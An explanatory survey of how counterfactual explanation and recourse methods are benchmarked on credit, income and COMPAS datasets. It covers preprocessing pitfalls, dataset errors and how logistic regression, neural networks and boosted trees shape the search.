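# Benchmarking counterfactual explanation methods on credit and income data

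## What a comparison of counterfactual explanation methods tests

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in their circumstances would have reversed a model's decision about them. For example, a bank's model might refuse a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year, but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, used this example to argue that a bank can explain a decision without disclosing how its model works. They wrote that such explanations can help a person understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. Research comparing methods is mostly about this last use.

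Many programs now search for such changes, and they often suggest different ones for the same person. To choose among them, researchers run them on the same trained models and the same public datasets of loan applicants, earners and criminal defendants. They then score each program on how many people it finds a successful change for and how large those changes are.

The models take a record, which is a list of features such as income, age and number of credit cards, and return either a favourable or an unfavourable outcome. A counterfactual is an altered version of a person's record that the model decides the other way. In the loan example, it is the applicant's record with £45,000 in the income field. An action is a specified set of feature changes, here "raise income by £15,000". An action that produces a counterfactual for one person may not do so for another. Someone on £20,000 who takes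 the same action ends up with £35,000, and the model may well refuse that record too. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) uses *h* for the model, *x* for a refused person's record and *a* for an action. The altered record is then *a*(*x*), and the action is effective for that person when *h*(*a*(*x*)) = 1, where 1 stands for the favourable outcome.

Recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing features. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) argues that machine learning should study recourse formally, and defines it relative to a fixed model. A bank that retrains its model next year may therefore refuse an applicant who did everything the old model required. Nobody can lower their age, so it is an immutable feature, and a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. A model that relies heavily on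 such features can leave some people without recourse, and a bank can take recourse away from others by tightening its approval threshold.

The affected population is everyone in the evaluation data who gets the unfavourable outcome from the model. Membership depends on the model's output, not on what happened later, so an applicant the model rejects is included even if they would have repaid. Two models trained on the same data will usually reject somewhat different people, so a method's scores on the two models are partly based on different groups.

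### One answer per person, or a few for everyone

A local method finds a separate counterfactual for each person, which suits credit applicants. In the United States, a lender that denies credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reason, and Ustun and colleagues proposed adding a list of exact changes that would lead to approval. These lists can be useful to applicants even if they differ completely from one applicant to the next.

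A counterfactual for one person is poorly suited to judging a model as a whole. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) considers people who decide whether to use a model at all, such as a loan manager who wants to know whether foreign workers face harder demands than other applicants. One person's counterfactual cannot answer that question. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) points out that it may even suggest that a model treats the sexes or races alike when the model is biased across the population. Ten thousand individual counterfactuals would reveal more, but they take a long time to compute and no auditor would read them all.

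A global method instead finds a few actions, rules or directions meant to work for the whole affected population. A limit on the number of actions is called an action budget, and Kavouras and colleagues set it at four in their main experiments. An auditor can quickly read four actions, consider what each would require people to do, and see whom they leave out. A bank could conceivably print them as general advice to refused applicants.

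Limiting the number of actions means that some people get an action that is not the best one for them. Kavouras and colleagues illustrate this with two refused people and a method that can return only one action. The easiest action for the second person does nothing for the first, so a method that returns it helps only half the population. A third action is harder than either person's easiest one, but it reverses both decisions. A global method therefore cannot just collect each person's easiest action and keep the most common ones, because the best shared action may not be among them. A comparison of global methods also has to consider both how many people a set of actions helps and how hard those actions are for them.

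The categories are not sharply separated. In GLOBE-CE, people share directions but travel different distances along them, so three directions could count as three actions or as several dozen, depending on whether each distance counts as a separate action. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle category of group-wise methods, which produce explanations for subgroups. It places GLANCE there, although GLANCE was introduced as a global method, and also runs it with a single group to compare it with the global methods.

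### From a dataset to a score

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) divides a comparison into five stages: data, preprocessing, model, recourse method and evaluation. It also specifies what each stage passes to the next. Other comparisons use much the same stages with different settings.

A comparison starts with a table of past cases with known outcomes. German Credit, for instance, holds 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad customers. The researchers clean the table, put the numerical features on a common scale, turn categories into columns of zeros and ones, and mark the immutable features, which the explanations may not change. Then they divide the records into a training set and a test set. Rawal and Lakkaraju split their data in half, while Ley and colleagues train on 80%. The split matters on a small dataset. Ley and colleagues estimate that half of German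 Credit would yield only about 150 refused applicants from whom a global method could learn its rules.

The researchers next fit a model to the training set, typically a logistic regression, a neural network or a set of boosted decision trees, and then keep it fixed. Recourse Bench enforces this by giving the explanation methods read-only access to the model. The later stages receive a function that returns a decision for any record, including hypothetical ones. Some methods also need access to the model's internals, so not every method can run on every model.

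The researchers then pass the test set through the model and keep the people it refuses. Ahmed and colleagues call this group the factual set. They randomly draw at most 50 refused people for each combination of dataset and model, because the smaller datasets often contain fewer and a common limit keeps the settings comparable.

Each method receives the same refused people, the same model and the same list of immutable features. A local method returns an altered record for each person, or nothing if its search fails. A global method that works with actions returns a short list of actions, and applying that list to everybody produces the altered records. To score the methods, the researchers feed the altered records back into the model, count how many now come out favourable, and measure how much each record has changed. Some scores also compare the altered records with real ones from the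 training data.

The results of a single run depend on chance, so careful comparisons repeat it. Researchers can split the data into five equal parts, or folds, and use each part once as the test set. They can also rerun everything with a different seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. With folds, they train a new model each time, and the people refused change too. The GLANCE experiments used five datasets, three types of model and five folds, which meant 75 trained models for the methods to explain. Recourse Bench covers roughly 200 compatible combinations of method, dataset and model.

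A method's score depends on every step in this chain. Furman and colleagues warn that when two studies use different data splits, feature encodings or models, a gap between two methods may come from the set-up and have little to do with the methods. A finding that method A beats method B therefore describes how they performed for a specific group of people, refused by a specific model, after the data were cleaned in a specific way.

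### Why there is no answer key

We can measure a credit model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the dataset's labels, which record who turned out to be a good customer. We can't score counterfactual explanations the same way, because no dataset records the right advice for a refused applicant. It is easy to check whether a counterfactual changes the model's decision, since this only requires running the model on the altered record, but a great many altered records pass this test.

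Ustun and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a person denied credit who could gain approval by cutting their credit cards from five to three, reducing their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. Counting changed features ranks opening the accounts last, because it involves two changes and the other options involve one each. Measuring distance requires first deciding how many dollars of debt are equivalent to one credit card. The right ranking cannot be determined from the model alone, because an applicant with no spare cash might find closing two cards by far the easiest option, while one who depends on those cards might not.

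Whoever picks a score also picks a view of what makes a change good, often without much argument. Ley and colleagues count any change of category as one unit, so on German Credit, changing one's telephone status counts as much as moving into a different employment category. They say that estimating the real difficulty of a change is a complex task, and they set it aside. The problem is older than machine learning. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one closest to the person's actual situation, but note that philosophers have long debated how to measure closeness between possible worlds without reaching agreement.

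Once cost is defined, the procedure of Ustun and colleagues can find the lowest-cost permitted action for a linear model, which adds up weighted features, or prove that none exists. An evaluator can then measure exactly how far another method falls short on that model. But most methods for more complicated models offer no such proof. When one of them finds no action for a person, either the search failed or no permitted action exists, and both cases lower the method's score by the same amount.

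Choosing the best small set of shared actions is even harder. Kavouras and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known procedure solves every case in reasonable time. Their proof holds even when the full list of allowed actions is given and cost is ignored. A list of 1,000 candidate actions contains about 41 billion different sets of four. The comparisons therefore rank methods against one another, and the top-ranked method's set could still be much worse than the best available.

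The result of a comparison can also depend on who chooses the measures. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, finds no clear guidance on which measures to use beyond checking that the decision changes. He observes that many methods directly optimise particular measures, that papers introducing a method generally show it ahead on selected measures, and that several common measures conflict with each other. A method that searches for the shortest distance should do well on distance, so a good score on that measure is fairly weak evidence that a refused applicant would prefer its advice.

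Few studies have asked applicants whether they would prefer a given counterfactual explanation. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a pilot in which 20 crowd workers helped test the usual measures against people's preferences, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) identifies a mismatch between what the measures quantify and what users regard as quality. Ahmed and colleagues accept this limitation in their own benchmark, describing its distance scores as proxies for what a person can do.

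### How the comparisons developed

Wachter and colleagues set out the basic idea of counterfactual explanations in 2017, explaining decisions for one person at a time. In 2020 Rawal and Lakkaraju introduced AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), the first framework to summarise recourse for a whole population, using a small set of if-then rules. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues released the *CARLA* software library in 2021 to run eleven local methods on shared datasets and models, because people had tended to choose whichever method had usable code. In 2023 Ley and colleagues introduced GLOBE-CE, which uses shared directions, and tested it against AReS on four datasets and three types of model. Kavouras and colleagues published GLANCE at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). GLANCE strictly limits the number of actions, and its evaluation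 added the Adult Income data to those four datasets. In June 2026 Ahmed and colleagues released Recourse Bench, which includes 27 methods and a procedure for checking each implementation against the claims of its original paper. CEL, released in July 2026, compares 14 local, global and group-wise methods on 18 datasets under a single protocol.

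## The five datasets and how they are prepared

Only two of the five standard datasets, German Credit and HELOC, describe people taking out a loan. Default Credit covers people who already hold a credit card, Adult Income comes from a census survey, and COMPAS comes from a county's criminal justice records. None of the five was collected to study recourse, but comparisons treat every row as an application that a model can refuse.

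The table shows the datasets as Kavouras and colleagues prepared them. The encoded width is the number of model input columns after each category is given its own column. The last column gives the share of rows with the unfavourable label, taken from Furman and colleagues for Adult and from Ley and colleagues for the other four datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Categorical features | Continuous features | Encoded width | Unfavourable label |
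|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Whether a borrower repays | 1,000 | 17 | 3 | 71 | 30% |
| HELOC | Whether a homeowner keeps up with a credit line | 9,871 | 0 | 23 | 23 | 53% |
| Default Credit | Whether a cardholder defaults | 30,000 | 9 | 14 | 91 | 22% |
| Adult Income | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 30,161 | 8 | 5 | 102 | 76% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends | 6,172 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 45% |

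These shares describe actual outcomes, but the affected population depends on whom the model refuses. On Default Credit, for example, Ley and colleagues' boosted trees refused only 16% of the training rows. Class balance and dataset size together determine how many people a score is based on. A fifth of German Credit is 200 people. If a model refuses 30% of them, effectiveness is measured on 60 people, and each one changes it by 1.7 percentage points. A fifth of Adult yields about 4,600 refused people, so each one changes effectiveness by only about 0.02 points.

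Class balance seems to matter less for the quality of individual counterfactuals. In *A Study on Counterfactual Explanations*, Zagorac (2024) tested two local methods on imbalanced datasets, including German Credit, Default Credit and Adult, and found the imbalance had minimal effect. Rebalancing the classes made the counterfactuals slightly more plausible, especially for the smaller class.

### German Credit

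Hans Hofmann, a statistics professor at the University of Hamburg, donated this dataset to the University of California, Irvine (UCI), which has distributed it since 1994. The rows are 1,000 clients of a south German bank, according to the documentation of *credit*, a version of the data for the R programming language. The loans date from 1973 to 1975. The bank granted all of them, so the data exclude rejected applicants. Of these loans, 300 are bad, a far higher share than the bank normally had, because the sample deliberately includes extra bad loans.

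Several features describe the loan: its size, its length in months and its purpose. These are probably the easiest to change, since an applicant can ask for a smaller loan. Others describe the applicant's savings, employment, housing and age, and whether the applicant has a telephone, which was informative in the 1970s.

The column descriptions in the 1994 release, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), are unreliable. For example, its list of loan purposes contains the entry "vacation - does not exist?". The statistician Ulrike Grömping worked out the correct descriptions in 2019. The repository now also offers a corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), whose entry warns of "severe errors in the coding information" in the original.

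One error in the 1994 descriptions of German Credit is that they give single men one code and women who are divorced, separated or married another. Single men actually share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), call experiments that extract a sex variable from German Credit "noisy at best". An auditor who used such a variable to compare recourse for men and women would be comparing two mixed groups.

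Grömping's correction also changes the meaning of the checking-account codes. People listed in the 1994 descriptions as having no checking account had at least 200 marks in one, or had their salary paid into it. Someone following a counterfactual based on the old descriptions could therefore close their account, when in the data keeping money in it is associated with better credit risk. The old descriptions also reverse the foreign-worker labels, which would mislead the loan manager in Rawal and Lakkaraju's example.

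These errors have little effect on a method's scores, because the program uses only the codes, and their meanings don't affect whether a change reverses the model's decision. A method could reach 100% effectiveness on German Credit with advice that is the opposite of what the borrower should do.

The loan amounts were transformed before release in a way that kept their order but not their values, and the formula is lost. A recommendation to borrow 1,000 marks less therefore can't be converted into a real amount of money.

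German Credit also comes with a cost matrix, which assigns a cost of 5 to accepting a bad customer and 1 to refusing a good one. If *p* is the probability that an applicant is a bad customer, accepting them has an expected cost of 5*p* and refusing them 1 − *p*, so the bank should accept only when 5*p* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/6. Ley and colleagues ignore the matrix when they train their models, and an ordinary classifier accepts anyone with *p* below 1/2. A bank that followed the matrix would refuse more people and demand larger improvements from them, so recourse on this dataset probably looks easier than it would be at such a bank.

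### HELOC

A home equity line of credit (HELOC) lets homeowners borrow against the value of their house. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released anonymised records of HELOC applications in 2018 for a competition on explainable machine learning. A borrower counts as bad if they fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the two years after opening the account.

All 23 features are numbers, mostly from the applicant's credit report. They include the age of the oldest account, the number of recent credit inquiries and the share of available credit in use. Applicants can pay down a balance or stop applying for new credit, but they can only wait for their oldest account to age. One feature is a risk score from an outside source. "Raise your outside risk score by ten points" would count as a successful action in a comparison, although it doesn't explain how the applicant could raise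 the score.

HELOC uses negative numbers as special codes. In FICO's data dictionary, −9 means no credit bureau record, −8 means no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 means a condition was not met. For example, a −7 under "months since most recent delinquency" means the applicant has no delinquency to count from, which is favourable information about the applicant rather than a missing value.

Ley and colleagues treat every negative value as missing. They drop duplicate rows and rows with no values, then replace each remaining gap with the median of its column. Kavouras and colleagues follow the same procedure. If the median time since the last delinquency is 15 months, an applicant who has never paid late enters the model as someone who paid late 15 months ago. If the model then refuses the applicant, a method may suggest raising the figure to 25 months, which means waiting ten months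 for a nonexistent delinquency to age. The evaluator would count this as a success, because the model approves the altered record, and would count the ten months as change the applicant has to make.

Leaving the codes in place causes a different distortion. A model that treats −7 as an ordinary number places "never late" next to "late this month", although these are the best and worst answers. A search that changes values in small steps could also suggest a value such as −3, which has no meaning.

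Furman and colleagues list 10,459 HELOC rows, 588 more than Kavouras and colleagues, and this difference matches the number of empty rows that the others dropped. The empty rows are identical, so a model that receives them makes the same prediction for all of them. If the model rejects half of all rows, including these, they make up about a tenth of the affected population, and any single change would help either all of them or none.

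### Default Credit

I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien published this dataset in 2009 with a study of methods for predicting credit card default. It covers 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank in 2005, during what *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes as a wave of defaults in Taiwan. It records each customer's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, and six months of bills, payments and repayment status. The model predicts whether the customer will default in the following month.

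Most of these features describe the past. A customer who paid two months late in June cannot change that, so a counterfactual that alters June's repayment status is useful only as advice for future months. A counterfactual may also suggest a higher credit limit, but the bank sets the limit. These people already have cards, so an unfavourable prediction doesn't mean they are refused anything in particular.

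### Adult Income

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi extracted the Adult data from the US Census Bureau's 1994 Current Population Survey. Each row is a person, with features such as age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The favourable outcome is an income above $50,000, which 24% of the people have.

On Adult, recourse means changing a prediction about earnings, because nobody decides whether to grant a person an income. A model can learn that married people earn more, and a counterfactual method can then suggest marriage, which reverses the prediction but may not raise the person's pay. This risk is easiest to see on Adult, but it exists on every dataset, because models learn which features correlate with the outcome, whether or not they cause it.

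The published data come in two files, the larger of which has 32,561 rows, the number Furman and colleagues list. Kavouras and colleagues remove rows with missing values, which explains nearly all of the drop to 30,161. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* uses 45,222 rows, the number left after combining both files and removing incomplete rows.

The main criticism of Adult concerns its income threshold. Ding and colleagues, in *Retiring Adult* (2021), proposed replacing the dataset with newer census data. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) cites their work for the finding that the results of fairness interventions are sensitive to the threshold. Recourse results are very likely sensitive to it too, since the threshold determines who is refused and how much they must change to reverse the decision. A threshold at the median income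 would put half the people on the unfavourable side instead of 76%, and many of those still on that side would be closer to the boundary. The threshold is also out of date, because $50,000 in 1994 had the buying power of more than $100,000 today.

The replacement for the income task uses the 2018 American Community Survey. It includes 1,664,500 people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100 in the past year. That is about 50 times as many people as in the larger Adult file. Ding and colleagues' software also lets researchers define their own tasks, and they provide a reconstruction of Adult that gives income as a number.

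Researchers in neighbouring fields have started using these alternatives to the original Adult data. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses both the reconstruction and the 2018 data, setting the income threshold at the median by default and then varying it. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) uses the newer data but keeps the $50,000 threshold, which Ding and colleagues had kept so that their task could replace Adult. The counterfactual benchmarks of 2026 still use the original Adult data.

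### COMPAS

COMPAS is the only one of the five datasets unrelated to credit or income. It is named after a program from Northpointe, now Equivant, that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. In 2016 it reported that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica published the data, which fairness researchers soon adopted, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still uses it as a case study.

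Researchers who compare counterfactual methods train their own models on these records instead of explaining Northpointe's program. The favourable outcome is a prediction that the defendant will not reoffend. The features include age group, sex, race, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and time spent in jail. Defendants can do little to change these, because age, sex and race are fixed and the others record past events. A counterfactual with two fewer prior offences may show what the model relies on, but a defendant cannot act on it.

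*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly required two full years of follow-up for people who had not reoffended but not for those who had. The two-year files therefore contain too many reoffenders. Kavouras and colleagues use one of these files. A model trained on it will probably overestimate the risk of reoffending, which enlarges the affected population and may also increase the changes people need for a favorable prediction.

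Bao and colleagues raised broader objections in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021). As *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises them, the outcome label doesn't measure what it should, no reliable ground truth exists to correct it, the records of race contain errors, and the other features carry racial bias. An arrest is only a partial indicator of an offence and depends on where police look. If police stop one group more often, its members accumulate longer records for the same conduct, and they will then need larger changes to alter a model's prediction. A comparison can measure the size of those changes accurately but can't separate the effect of behaviour from that of policing.

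*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these concerns but uses COMPAS because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on the same data. It presents its results only as a technical comparison. Another advantage of familiar datasets, according to Fabris and colleagues, is that readers can see that nobody made up the data to suit the algorithm. Both arguments support using COMPAS to compare how well programs search, but not to draw conclusions about defendants. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

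### Encoding and scaling

One-hot encoding converts categories into columns of zeros and ones. A housing feature with the values "rent", "own" and "free" becomes three columns, and a tenant's record reads 1, 0, 0. Moving from renting to owning changes two columns, which gives a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. A feature with only two values can fit in a single column, and switching between them then gives a distance of 1.

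Researchers disagree about which features of German Credit are categorical. The original documentation, which WU Vienna hosts, lists 13 categorical and 7 numerical features. Kavouras and colleagues count 17 and 3. They apparently reclassified the four numerical features that take only a few values, which are the instalment rate, the time at the current address, the number of loans at the bank and the number of dependants. Treating these four as categorical gives exactly their encoded width of 71. Furman and colleagues count 11 and 7, which leaves out two of the 20 features.

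Turning an ordered feature into categories discards the order. In Default Credit, six of the nine features that Kavouras and colleagues treat as categorical appear to be the monthly repayment records. Their model therefore receives "one month late" and "two months late" as unrelated labels, and going from eight months late to fully paid up is a single change of category, the same as going from two months late to one month late.

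Dropping a column from Adult can have a similar effect. The original data record education twice, as a named level and as a number. Kavouras and colleagues drop the number as redundant, but only the number puts the levels in order. Without it, an action can't be defined as an increase of two levels. It can only change one named level to another, and unless the researchers add a rule, the new level can be lower.

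Keeping a column can also cause problems. Kavouras and colleagues remove one of Adult's six numerical features and count five, so their data evidently still include the census weight. The Census Bureau assigns this number to indicate roughly how many Americans a respondent represents. A method that is free to change it could advise someone to increase it, which a person cannot do. Kavouras and colleagues do remove the customer number from Default Credit, because it carries no useful information.

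Furman and colleagues, like Ahmed and colleagues, use min-max scaling for numerical features. It replaces a value *x* with (*x* − min)/(max − min), so that each feature runs from 0 to 1. In Adult, capital gains range from $0 to $99,999 and weekly working hours range from 1 to 99. After scaling, an extra $10,000 in capital gains is a change of 0.10, and so is working ten more hours a week. A method that looks for the smallest change would treat these two changes as equally easy to make.

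Researchers also commonly divide each feature by its standard deviation. The extra capital gains would then count about two-thirds more than the extra hours, because most people have no capital gains and the standard deviation is small compared with the full range. The same method could therefore give a person different advice depending on how the researchers scaled the data. Ley and colleagues' cost measure instead divides continuous features into bins, which weights the features differently again.

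### Features that methods may not change

Researchers also choose which features to treat as immutable. Ahmed and colleagues fix sex and age on Adult, and age group, race and sex on COMPAS. They let criminal history change, and because it is the main feature left on COMPAS, nearly any successful counterfactual there has to alter the defendant's past record. If criminal history were also fixed, the methods would have almost no features left to change and would find recourse for few people or none.

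Making more features immutable can only remove possible actions, so it can never improve the best achievable result. Comparisons that treat different features as immutable therefore involve different tasks, even when the dataset and model are the same. Kavouras and colleagues illustrate their definition of an action with one that changes a person's country to the United States and adds 2 to their education number. The example seems to come from Adult, where the country column records national origin. A method that is allowed to use this action has an advantage over one that isn't, even though people can't change their national origin.

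Fixing age also has a drawback, because some changes take years. A counterfactual that adds a degree but holds age constant describes someone who earned the degree instantly. The model scores the person at their current age, but they would be several years older by the time they had the degree and might get a different prediction. Allowing age to increase but not decrease would be more realistic, provided the method also linked the increase to the time the other changes take.

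### Which comparison uses which data

The major comparisons overlap less than their shared dataset names suggest.

| Dataset | Ley and colleagues | Kavouras and colleagues | Furman and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in special tests |
| HELOC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the main results |
| Default Credit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, as "Credit" |
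| Adult Income | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COMPAS | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues use German Credit to test whether methods can offer several different options. They also use it, together with the corrected version, to test whether advice still holds after the model changes. They use HELOC only to check claims from earlier papers. Their fourth main dataset is Boston Housing, where each row is a neighbourhood and every feature can be changed. No individual could act on a counterfactual for a neighbourhood, so this dataset tests little besides the search procedure.

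The source of the "Credit" data in Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark is unclear. They cite Give Me Some Credit, a 2011 competition on the data science site Kaggle, but they list "isMale" among the immutable features, and Give Me Some Credit has no column for sex. Default Credit, a separate dataset, does have one. Furman and colleagues include both, with 16,714 rows for Give Me Some Credit and 30,000 for Default Credit.

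Ahmed and colleagues most likely used a condensed version of Default Credit and cited the wrong source. Their models' accuracy fits this explanation poorly, because it is about 71%, while predicting that everyone repays would be 78% accurate on the full Default Credit data. Ahmed and colleagues may have balanced the two classes first. Either way, their version has 20 encoded columns and Kavouras and colleagues' version has 91, so a distance measured on one is a poor guide to a distance on the other.

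Adult is therefore the only one of the five datasets that all three comparisons after Ley and colleagues' certainly use in their main experiments. Even with Adult, Kavouras and colleagues give their models 102 columns, while Ahmed and colleagues give theirs 51.

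## The models being explained: logistic regression, neural networks and boosted trees

Kavouras and colleagues explain three types of model on every dataset: a logistic regression, a neural network, and boosted decision trees built with XGBoost. Each type gives a record a score and approves it if the score is high enough. The types differ in how the score responds when a feature changes. Search methods have to work with that response, so one that does well on one type of model can fail on another, even with the same data and immutable features.

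### Logistic regression

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the intercept to get a score. With two features, the score is *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. The model converts the score into a probability of the favourable outcome, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), which exceeds one half exactly when *s* exceeds zero. With the usual cut-off of one half, the decision boundary is the set of records where *s* = 0, which is a straight line with two features and a plane with three.

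Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the intercept is −5 and an applicant's record is (1, 1). The score is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, so the model predicts refusal. Changing the record by (*d*₁, *d*₂) adds 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ points. Among changes of equal length, the one in the direction of the weights adds the most, so the shortest change that reaches the boundary is some multiple *t* of (2, 1). It adds 4*t* + *t* = 5*t* points, and the applicant needs 2, so *t* = 0.4. The nearest counterfactual is (1.8, 1.4), at a straight-line distance of √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.89. (Strictly, this record is on the boundary, and a counterfactual must be slightly beyond it.) For any logistic regression, the distance is the shortfall in points divided by the length of the weight vector, here 2/√5.

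The answer changes if we minimize the sum of the absolute changes instead. One unit of the first feature adds 2 points and one unit of the second adds only 1, so the smallest plan raises only the first feature, from 1 to 2, for a total change of 1. The previous plan has a total change of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to produce advice about a single feature, while minimizing straight-line distance spreads the change over every feature with a nonzero weight.

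An applicant's distance from the boundary also depends on the cut-off. A bank that followed the German Credit cost matrix would approve only applicants with at least a 5/6 chance of repaying. This shifts the boundary without tilting it, and the same applicant's shortest distance to it grows from 0.89 to 1.61.

Logistic regression is convenient for global methods because adding a given amount to a feature changes everyone's score by the same number of points. If a direction adds *g* > 0 points per unit travelled, a refused person with score *s* reaches the boundary after −*s*/*g* units. Every refused person has a finite shortfall, so if everyone travels as far as the worst-placed person needs to, the model approves them all. In the example, raising the first feature adds 2 points per unit. A person at −2 needs one unit and a person at −10 needs five, so raising the first feature by five (plus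 the tiny push) works for both. When numeric features have no limits, any direction that raises the score will reverse every refusal if followed far enough, so 100% effectiveness is easy to reach and methods should be compared on cost alone.

This argument fails for categorical features, because a person can switch from renting to owning only once. After the best available switch in every categorical feature, further switches cannot help. GLOBE-CE, which shifts people's features along shared directions, reversed 99.9% of refusals by the logistic regression on HELOC, where every feature is numeric. On German Credit, where 17 of the 20 features are categorical, it reversed only 57%. GLANCE reversed all of them on German Credit with four actions, so effective changes did exist.

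### Neural networks

A neural network computes many weighted sums, passes each through a simple non-linear function, and feeds the results into further sums. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard network in the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues has two layers of these sums, with 64 and 32 units. Its score is made up of many flat pieces tilted at different angles, so an extra £1,000 of income can raise one applicant's score and lower another's. The decision boundary bends for the same reason.

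Many methods search for counterfactuals on a neural network using its gradient, which measures how fast the score rises with each feature. They compute the gradient at the person's record, take a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeat, usually with a penalty for moving far. On a logistic regression, the gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so the search crosses the decision boundary if the features are numeric and free to change. On a neural network, the search can stop at a local maximum where the score is still too low to change the decision.

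An uphill search can miss a counterfactual even in a network with one feature. Let *r*(*z*) be *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise, and let the score be −2 + *r*(*x*) − 2*r*(*x* − 1) + 3*r*(*x* − 3). An applicant at *x* = 0.5 scores −1.5. The score rises to −1 at *x* = 1, falls to −3 at *x* = 3, then rises to zero at *x* = 4.5. A search that only moves uphill from 0.5 stops near 1 and finds no counterfactual, although the model approves every applicant above 4.5. For an applicant below zero, the slope is zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

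In Ahmed and colleagues' results, the gradient-based method of Wachter and colleagues did worse on the neural network than on the linear model. Its validity fell from 1.00 to 0.74 on the COMPAS data and from 1.00 to 0.70 on the Credit data. The time to process 50 people rose from under a second to about 40 seconds on both datasets. Part of the loss may come from settings, since Ahmed and colleagues used each method's published defaults without tuning them for each model.

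Exact search is possible on small networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once a solver fixes which ones are on, the rest of the problem is linear. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, applied this approach to networks with layers of 16 and 8 units, trained on 21 public datasets. For each of 3,755 predictions, they found a set of features whose change reverses the decision and proved that no smaller part of the set would suffice. The average search took 0.31 seconds. Larger networks are harder to search because they have far more on-off patterns, although a solver can discard most of them without examining them. 24 units have about 17 million patterns, while the 96 units in Ahmed and colleagues' network have up to 8 × 10²⁸.

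### Boosted trees

A decision tree sends a record through a series of tests, such as whether income is at least £32,000, until the record reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors of the earlier trees. A record's score is the sum of the numbers from the leaves it reaches, plus a constant.

A boosted model might have two trees that test only income. The first adds 0.6 points if income is at least £32,000 and subtracts 0.6 otherwise. The second adds 0.5 if income is at least £45,000 and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. Applicants on £25,000 and £31,999 both score −1.1. At £32,000 the score jumps to 0.1 and the model approves.

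The score of a boosted-tree model changes in steps. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. Raising income beyond £45,000 doesn't increase the score any further, as it would with logistic regression. The score can also fall as income rises. A third tree might subtract 1.5 points for incomes above £60,000 because a few high earners in the training data defaulted, and an applicant whose income rose past that level would then lose the approval.

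*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) exploits one advantage of the steps, which is that a search only has to consider a finite number of regions. If the trees use ten thresholds for a feature, the thresholds divide its range into 11 intervals, and the model treats all values within an interval identically. Each region is a box that combines one interval per feature. With HELOC's 23 features and ten thresholds each, there would be about 9 × 10²³ boxes, far too many to list.

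Khouna and colleagues use a constraint solver. It picks an interval for each numeric feature and one leaf in each tree. The leaves must be consistent with the intervals, and their values must add up to an approval. The solver searches for the permitted combination that requires the smallest change, and when it finishes, it has proved that no smaller change would work. They tested models with 100 trees of depth 5 on ten datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and credit card defaults. Their solver and an older one both finished within 15 minutes on more than 99% of the queries. For random forests, which combine trees trained separately, the new solver's median time on those four datasets was between two and five seconds. These runs allowed every feature to change, including age, though the solver can also hold features fixed.

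Other recent work also uses the structure of trees. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) indexes the boxes in advance, then finds a person's nearest counterfactual by looking up the closest approved box. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes each record by the leaf values it receives. The model's score is the sum of these values, so the difference between two records' scores splits exactly into contributions from the trees. However, a search can't choose the values freely, because the same income has to be consistent with the chosen leaf in every tree.

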